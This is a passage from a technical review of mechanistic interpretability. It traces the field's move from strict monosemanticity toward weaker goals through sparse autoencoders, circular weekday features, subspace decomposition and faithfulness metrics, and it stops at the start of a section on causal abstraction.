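# Weaker targets than strict monosemanticity for decomposing neural networks

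## 2020 to 2023: one concept per unit as the goal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs are good, but no one specifies what those weights compute, so researchers must work it out afterward. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The last two steps can only be as good as the choice of parts. From 2020 to 2023, the leading idea was that each part should represent exactly one concept. Much of the work since then has been about what to aim for if such parts can't be found.

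### Neurons and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input position. In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. In a layer where a function such as ReLU acts on each entry separately, each entry is called a neuron.

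Neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts of a decomposed network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the fundamental units of networks are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They also proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1 they found neurons that detect curves, and they supported this by setting a curve detector's weights by hand and getting much the same behaviour. But the same network has a neuron that fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections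 that nobody can examine separately. They hoped to "unfold" the network into pure features.

Why would a network mix its concepts in this way? The usual explanation is superposition: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A small case shows how that can work. Take three features and a layer of two dimensions, and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

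$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The dot product of the activation with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. The reading is 1 for the first feature, which is correct, and −½ for each of the other two, although neither is present. These false readings are interference, and they occur because the arrows overlap. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which gives (1, 0, 0), the same as the input.

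Recovery gets worse when features occur together. With the first two features both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the threshold leaves the right features at half their strength. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, the weaker feature's reading is −0.1, so the threshold removes it. With all three at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

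Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training finds such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features through a narrow layer and then recover it. Without a ReLU at the output, the networks kept only as many features as the layer had dimensions, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, they did the same for features that were always present, but packed in more as the features became rarer, first as pairs of opposite arrows and then in other shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31, so a threshold at zero would let the false signal through. To block it, the trained networks learned a slight negative bias, which in effect raises the threshold. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear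 how much of this carries over to real networks. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still call the effect of interference on the weights a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a whole model and not just its behaviour on one example.

### Sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic tried to train networks without superposition. They gave up this approach because training can favor neurons with several meanings even when there is no superposition. Suppose four equally likely features each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

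So they left the network as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked along the same lines in parallel. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength for every learned unit, or latent, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

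$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising the constant $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input. L0 is easy to understand but hard to train on directly, because a count does not change smoothly, so training uses the sum of strengths instead.

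Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), a transcoder reads the input of an MLP (the block of a language model that processes each position separately through a layer of neurons) and predicts the block's output as a sparse sum of directions. It can therefore replace a whole step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs as well.

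To check whether the network uses a latent, researchers ablate it by removing its contribution from the activation, then run the rest of the network and see what changes. One latent found by Bricken and colleagues fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Ablating it made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. Since the autoencoder is trained without access to the network's later computation, this is good evidence that the latent is more than a pattern in the data.

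Towards Monosemanticity (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its MLP, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the MLP's activations. For the most studied dictionary, which had 4,096 latents, one team member scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents. The improvement over neurons is hard to dispute, though it rests on one rater's scores for 162 units.

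### What the strict goal demands

Bricken and colleagues said they were looking for a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are made. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return blurred versions of it. They took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

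Strict monosemanticity, as a goal for a whole dictionary, combines four requirements that are worth separating because a dictionary can meet some and fail others.

Single meaning requires that each unit stand for only one concept. The Arabic latent comes close, at least where it fires strongly. Uniqueness requires that each concept have only one unit. The Arabic latent fails this test because it does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent fires instead. Completeness requires that the list leave no concept out. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's output, they kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and 94.5% with their largest dictionary, so even that dictionary was incomplete. Indivisibility requires that no unit split into finer ones. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64,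 a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, but the dictionary with 4,096 had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary text.

The base64 case also shows that the demands can conflict. The larger dictionary breaks uniqueness if the concept is "base64", and the smaller one breaks indivisibility if the concept is "digit in base64". Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, generalize this problem. They state the one-to-one ideal as a matching between units and concepts, and add that no unit may lie unused and that few units may be active on any one input, since nobody can read an explanation with a thousand terms. If a layer has some ideal number of concepts, a dictionary with fewer units must omit or merge concepts, and one with more must leave units dead or give several units to the same concept. All the demands therefore presuppose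 a fixed list of concepts at a fixed level of detail, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Bricken and colleagues already suspected that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question, and they doubted that every feature needs to be one-dimensional. Later work found that larger dictionaries do not settle on a final list of features.

### Measuring a single meaning

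Most measurement has focused on whether each unit has a single meaning, which looks like the easiest requirement to check one unit at a time. But Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, find no consensus on how to define or measure this property.

The most common method is automated labelling. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short label, and a model then uses only that label to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Bricken and colleagues collected 540 such predictions for each latent and correlated them with the true activation strengths. Variants that need less compute predict only whether a passage, or one highlighted token in it, activates the latent. Zhang and Wang show how such a yes-or-no test can go wrong. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los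 Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" will score perfectly because the model correctly predicts no activation anywhere. A low score is also ambiguous, because the labelling model may have written a bad label. The procedure is also correlational, since it tests when a latent fires but not what the network does with it.

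Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore dropped the label. In their intruder test, a judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers served as the human judges and averaged 65% on 56 latents from a small language model. The scores of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, correlated with theirs at 0.85. The test is cleaner, but it can miss a rare second meaning. If a latent spends 5% of its activity on something unrelated, all four passages will show the main meaning about four times in five. The four also come from the same tenth of the latent's range of strengths, so a latent whose meaning shifts with strength may pass. Paulo and Belrose tested for this with five activating passages, one of them from a different tenth. If a latent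 is yes-or-no and has a single meaning, a judge should do no better than chance at finding that passage. In the easiest case, with four strong passages and one weak one, a model found it 51% of the time, and they ruled out the possibility that most latents are both yes-or-no and monosemantic.

Concept-separation scores start from labelled data instead. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) record how strongly a unit fires on examples of each known concept. They then measure how far apart the resulting distributions are using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. Sparse autoencoders scored higher than the neurons of the original models. But separation is a weaker property than single meaning, because a unit that fires weakly for one concept, moderately for a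 second and strongly for a third would get a perfect score while responding to all three. The score also misses any concept that nobody labelled.

The choice of measure can also change whether larger dictionaries look better. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, larger dictionaries separated concepts better. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matching latents followed. They found that larger dictionaries could do worse. The first study used language models and the second used image models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but together they give little support to the claim that larger dictionaries are more monosemantic.

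*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for image latents that needs no labels. The score is the average similarity, according to a separate image model, between the images that activate a latent. Filus and Pokuciński computed it with three such models and found the highest scores with CLIP, which places even unrelated images close together, and the lowest with DINOv3, which spreads them out. The score therefore depends partly on which image model is used.

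The best example of current practice is DAME, a measure that Zhang and Wang published in October 2026. It still tests a latent's label, but with a harder task. A judge sees three passages, on which the latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and must put them in order using only the label. A random guess is right one time in six. Against labels that deliberately swapped "strong" and "moderate", DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 artificial latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. DAME also groups latents by dominance, their average share of the total activity on an input, so that many rarely used latents cannot hide a few important bad ones.

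Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, 61.8% of orderings were correct for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs did not show it. It is more striking that over a third of the orderings were wrong in both groups, although some of those errors surely came from the labelling model or the judge. The dominant latents were also more often near-duplicates of others. In one dictionary, a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on words like "its" and "whose" were rarely active together, but Zhang and Wang found that adding either one's direction to the network's activations shifted its predictions in nearly the same way. The two latents therefore violate uniqueness, even though each could pass a test of single meaning.

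For completeness the usual stand-in is reconstruction error, which shows that something is missing without showing which concept. Indivisibility fares worst. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly and does not break it up further within the chosen scheme. That makes indivisibility a decision by the analyst, where in 2023 it was still a conjecture about the network. The weaker targets proposed since then make similar concessions, each at a different point:

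| Weaker target | What it asks for | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at a chosen resolution | An accurate account of the network at a level of detail the analyst picks | Indivisibility: a finer account may exist |
| Several levels of detail | Broad and narrow units side by side | Uniqueness: a broad and a narrow unit can cover the same concept |
| Subspaces as units | Units with several dimensions in place of single directions | Single meaning in its narrowest form: one unit can hold a whole family of related values |
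| Few active mechanisms | Few parts of the computation in use on any input | The matching of units to concepts: one mechanism may serve many |
| Usefulness for a task | Units that do a practical job better than simpler methods | Completeness: concepts that the task does not need may be missing |

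## 2024 to 2025: concepts that need more than one dimension

A latent in a sparse autoencoder has one direction and one strength, so it can represent only how much of something is present. Bricken and colleagues had already doubted that every feature works this way. The days of the week, for example, have an order that loops. In 2024 researchers began to let a unit be a subspace, a flat region of activation space spanned by one or more directions, such as a line or a plane. The unit can then represent a family of related values, and the activation's position in the subspace determines which value is present.

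### Weekdays on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $k$ on a circle of radius 1:

$$p_k=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, and Sunday sits next to Monday. "Two days later" is then a rotation by 4π/7, or 102.9 degrees:

$$p_{k+2}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{4\pi}{7} & -\sin\frac{4\pi}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{4\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{4\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix}p_k\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.22 & -0.97\\ 0.97 & -0.22\end{pmatrix}p_k$$

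The same matrix works for every day, including those that wrap around the end of the week.

If a unit kept only the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday would both have the value 0.62. Two days after Tuesday is Thursday, at −0.90, and two days after Sunday is Tuesday, at 0.62, so adding two days would have to turn 0.62 into two different numbers. A slightly tilted direction would give all seven days different values, and a lookup table could then find the answer. But no rule that multiplies by a constant and adds a constant could, because such a rule can map seven points on a line onto themselves only by leaving them in place or reversing their order. Seven separate directions, one per day, would store the weekday, but as seven unrelated concepts with no order among them.

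### When a plane holds one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when several dimensions hold one feature and when they hold several features side by side. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point in $d$-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. One is that the groups are separable, meaning statistically independent:

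$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

Their example is latitude and longitude. The other is that the feature is a mixture:

$$p(a,b)=w\,p(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p(a,b),\qquad 0<w<1$$

Here δ is a spike at zero, so a share $w$ of the probability lies in a lower-dimensional region, separate from the rest. If each dog breed had its own direction, the breeds would form a mixture, because a text about a poodle would use only the poodle direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it.

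Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with a number. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. In a plane they tried 1,000 angles. A value near zero means the feature is separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line:

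$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

They set ε to 0.1 and searched for the fullest band by gradient descent. A large share suggests a mixture.

In an ideal weekday circle with seven exact, equally likely points, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to name a day, whatever the rotation, so the feature is far from separable. Its mixture index is 29%, because a line through Tuesday and Sunday holds two sevenths of the probability. A continuous ring scores about 22%, so the index barely distinguishes the two shapes. Under the exact definition, however, the ring is irreducible and the seven points are a mixture, like the dog breeds. Activations for one weekday vary with context, which blurs the points, so the feature is no longer strictly a mixture. Still, whether the weekday feature is irreducible seems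 to depend on what, if anything, lies between the days.

### The circles in real models, and what became of them

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features without knowing them in advance. They expected a dictionary to cover an irreducible plane with many latents whose directions lie close together, so they clustered latents by direction, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and tested the resulting points for irreducibility. In GPT-2 small (2019), the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a ring in calendar order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 clusters on a score that combined the two indices. In Mistral 7B (2023), the days and months reappeared, but the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 clusters by hand and found nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They could not say whether such features are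 rare or their method misses most of them.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, got 29. On 144 prompts about months, they got 125 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right. For the two stronger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map to read the day's position on the circle from the activation's five main directions of variation. They replaced that position with another day's, set the rest of the activation to its average, and let the model finish its computation. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions off the circle, the answer depended on the angle. They concluded that the circle is the basic unit of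 computation in these tasks.

Work from 2026 still finds the circle but revises two interpretations of it. One is that the model adds by rotating around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the circle in Llama-3.1-8B where the model reads the name of the day or month. But at the last position of the prompt, where the model combines the name with the number, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer had started to form by layer 18. At layer 18 the model does ordinary addition. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the part of the activation that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". They also moved sums from month questions into an addition prompt. Sums of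 3 and 15 produced different numbers there, although both mean March in a month question. Even when the sum came from a month question that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

So the rotation by 4π/7 correctly describes what weekday arithmetic requires, but not how this model does the calculation. The 2024 intervention results still hold, because they showed only that models read the day from the circle, not that they compute the answer by rotating it.

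The other reading is that the ring represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues took as evidence for this that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but found them small. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while the gaps between days are 44 to 60 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours, compared with one to two hours for an equally large push along a direction outside the ring. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either, because the activation moved inwards while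 staying close to one day's angle.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation round the ring in equal steps at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. These results favour seven discrete states, the case in which the exact definition gives the unwelcome result. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks a model's natural states. They also studied a concept that has only seven values, and a concept such as colour could well behave differently.

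### Many latents on one manifold

The values of one concept can lie on a smooth curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. The simplest closed manifold is a ring. When Engels and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with two latents on points from a circle, it needed both for every input. With ten latents, the directions spread around the circle and only some were active on each input, a pattern known as tiling. The sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, explains much of this. Two perpendicular latents need strengths of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, to represent a point halfway between them at distance 1 from the origin, while a latent pointing straight at it needs only 1.

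Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature that fills a whole sphere, a suitable extra direction lowers the penalised loss even if the dictionary already has a perfect set of axes, provided the penalty isn't too strong. They also bound how many directions a feature of dimension $d$ needs if at most $k<d$ latents may be active and the reconstruction error may not exceed ε. For points at distance $t$ from the origin, the number is at least

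$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on ε. For a ring with one active latent the exponent is 1, so each halving of the error doubles the bound.

There is also no correct set of tiles. Engels and colleagues saw no natural choice of directions on the circle, and the older problem of separating a signal into independent subspaces has the same ambiguity. The method in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* can determine each source only up to a rotation within its subspace. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish tiling from a second way to capture a manifold, in which a compact group of latents spans all of it. No single latent shows the circle in either case. A tile that fires around Monday could pass any test of single meaning and still reveal nothing about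 the order of the week. Chris Olah thinks tiling makes explanations longer but not false.

Tiling may also use up the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget problem: $N$ latents to share out among features, with $n_i$ going to feature $i$. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that its loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation equalises the gain from one more latent across features, which gives

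$$n_i\propto i^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1 and the number of features the dictionary finds grows in proportion to $N$. If β is smaller, the latents pile up on the most common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as

$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

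Michaud and colleagues left open whether real dictionaries are in this regime. The values above are roughly their estimates, with α taken from how often the latents of public dictionaries fire and β from artificial hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But the spheres are probably unrealistic. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, and the autoencoder learned a set of axes. The weekday circles of 2024 vary in this way, since their strongest direction of variation is intensity, which makes the ring more of a cone. The dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined for a Gemma language model also contained few near-identical directions. However, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents in a Mistral 7B dictionary that respond to the names of the twelve months. If the cone argument is right, some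 of that splitting must have another cause. Block-sparse featurizers, introduced in 2026, avoid the problem by making each unit of the dictionary a subspace.

### Cutting a whole layer into subspaces

Clustering latents finds subspaces one at a time, and only those that the autoencoder has already covered. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead divide up the entire activation space at once, without labels. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, learns a rotation matrix $R$, cuts the rotated activation into blocks of coordinates, and makes each point's nearest neighbour within each block as close as possible:

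$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big),\qquad \hat h_n=Rh_n,\quad R^\top R=I$$

Here $s$ runs over the blocks, $n$ over $N$ activations, and $n^*$ is the nearest neighbour of $n$ in block $s$.

This should separate concepts if, as Huang and Hahn suppose, features come in groups of which at most one member is active at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". If a block holds exactly one group, its points fall on a few lines and every point has a close neighbour. A wrong partition mixes groups and scatters the points. A second, statistical argument doesn't assume such groups. Distances to neighbours track entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the blocks lowers the statistical dependence among them. During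 training, the method also estimates the mutual information between blocks and merges any pair for which it is too high.

In an artificial network that compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn's method recovered one six-dimensional subspace for each group. In GPT-2 small, they tested it on five pieces of information that earlier studies had located, such as the starting year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They swapped one subspace at a time with its counterpart from an altered prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and approaches 1 if only one matters. They consider 0.6 a good partition. Their method averaged 0.71, clusters of sparse autoencoder directions 0.56, and random subspaces 0.21.

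That lead is clear but somewhat overstated. The 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, chosen on the same five tests, and the other settings went as low as 0.52. Before any adjustment for the size of the subspaces, the clusters did better on two of the five tests.

The inspected subspaces of one GPT-2 layer included ones for the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the text's topic. Huang and Hahn tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked which prize he won. A 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall of the true answer, and a 64-dimensional one affected only copying from the prompt. No one has traced the full computation in that model, so there is no independent confirmation of the split.

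The main limitation they state is that the method is coarse. In the language models, every block started with at least 32 dimensions and merging only makes blocks larger, so the method could not isolate a two-dimensional weekday plane or a small variable such as sentiment in its own block. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. The method also assumes that the subspaces are exactly perpendicular, which real ones may not be.

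### One concept or several?

Both the 2024 definition and neighbour distance minimisation use statistics to decide what belongs together, so the answer can change with the text even when the network stays the same. For example, if a text collection mentions towns spread evenly over a rectangular region, latitude and longitude are independent and the feature is separable. If it mentions only harbours around a round island, they form a ring and the feature is irreducible. Huang and Hahn ran into this problem when they collected GPT-2's activations on a different set of texts, and the best average fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They also expect their method to merge a city's country with its continent, because one largely determines the other, although a person can ask about either alone.

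The shape of a representation is better established than its interpretation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove for simple word-embedding models that the months must form a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how correlated features can overlap so that they reinforce each other, so the overlap between neighbouring months need not cause interference. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle survives even after deleting every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season. A circle is therefore primarily evidence about language, and it can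 appear in a model that never computes with it, as in GPT-2.

Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions instead. A subspace counts as a representation for a set of prompts if swapping its content from one prompt into another always produces the other prompt's answer, and it is minimal if no smaller subspace works. A claim of this kind is easier to refute than a degree of reducibility, since one failed swap is enough. They set the definition aside because someone must choose the prompts first, which rules out an unsupervised search. The definition also makes the number of dimensions depend on the question. For "two days later", the weekday plane needs both of its dimensions. To tell whether a day is on the weekend, one direction could be enough. Along the line that points midway between Saturday and Sunday, those two days have a coordinate of 0.90 and no other day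 has one above 0.23.

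## 2024 to 2026: faithfulness to what the network does

A swap test evaluates a subspace by what the network does with its content, and the same standard can apply to a whole decomposition. One can replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and compare the outputs with the original ones. If the outputs barely change, the decomposition is behaviourally faithful. This test doesn't require a list of the network's true concepts. The proposal is to require behavioural faithfulness first and interpret the decomposition's units only afterwards.

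### Loss recovered and compute recovered

The usual score is loss recovered. A language model's loss is its average penalty for predicting the next token badly. Let $L$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_0$ the loss when zeros replace it:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}$$

A reconstruction scores 100% if substituting it for the original activations leaves the network's loss unchanged, and 0% if it does no better than substituting zeros. Bricken and colleagues reported scores of this type, 79% and 94.5%, for their one-layer model.

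The baseline of zeros can be far too easy to beat. Large language models keep a running activation, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Setting it to zero ruins the predictions, so $L_0$ is very high and even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the intact model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed one a loss of 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.5 scores 95%.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring an autoencoder by the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the original model running on the autoencoder's reconstruction. The paper's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's residual stream. It recovered 98.2% of the loss on the old score but reached only 10% on the new one, meaning that GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted only as well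 as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The second figure better reflects how much performance is lost, but computing it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models.

Neither score alone can identify a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder that uses one latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly, without explaining any of them, by giving each its own latent.

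### Why a small error can do harm

Reconstruction error weights every direction of activation space equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose an activation has two entries, $a=\pm10$ and $b=\pm1$, and the next layer uses only $b$. A reconstruction that gets $a$ exactly right and sets $b$ to zero has a squared error of 1 out of a total of 101, so it captures 99% of the variation but loses everything the next layer uses. A reconstruction that gets $b$ right and sets $a$ to zero captures only 1% of the variation but leaves the output unchanged. To a first approximation, an error $e$ changes the output by $Je$, where the matrix $J$ holds the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation, so the direction of the error matters as much as its length.

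Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore dropped reconstruction from the training objective. They inserted the autoencoder into a frozen model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder on

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,\,y)+\phi\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the model's predictions without and with the autoencoder, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they coincide. In GPT-2 small, whose loss is 3.139, they compared three dictionaries at layer 6 that harm predictions about equally:

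| What the autoencoder learns to match | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active latents by more than half. But the activations in later layers then drifted far from their original values, and two runs with different random starting points learned quite different latents. Many dictionaries can evidently lead to the same output by different routes. Behavioural faithfulness is thus weaker than mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the same computation as well as the same result. The variant in the last row adds a penalty for errors in later layers:

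$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

In this formula $l$ is the layer with the autoencoder, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with it, and $\beta$ sets the weight. This brought the later activations back to about where ordinary autoencoders leave them and made the latents stable across runs. Automated labelling scores were no worse than for ordinary latents. Training took two to three and a half times as long.

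A good loss score is no longer independent evidence once the loss is the training target. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so one may as well optimise for it. That is a fair defence of the method, but the later-layer errors and the comparison between runs are then more informative checks than the loss.

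They also concluded that ordinary autoencoders use capacity on patterns in the data that the network hardly uses. Later work weakens that conclusion. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss and mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training, except at the highest sparsity. Adjusting a trained autoencoder with a rank-2 matrix captured over half of the benefit. A good part of the gap therefore seems to come from one easily corrected error, and the ordinary latents may not be the wrong ones. On practical tasks, the fine-tuned autoencoders improved on some measures and declined on others.

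Every such score also depends on the text that researchers use. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on five text collections. Those trained on text the model had written preserved predictions more evenly across the collections than those trained on web text.

### Causal abstraction

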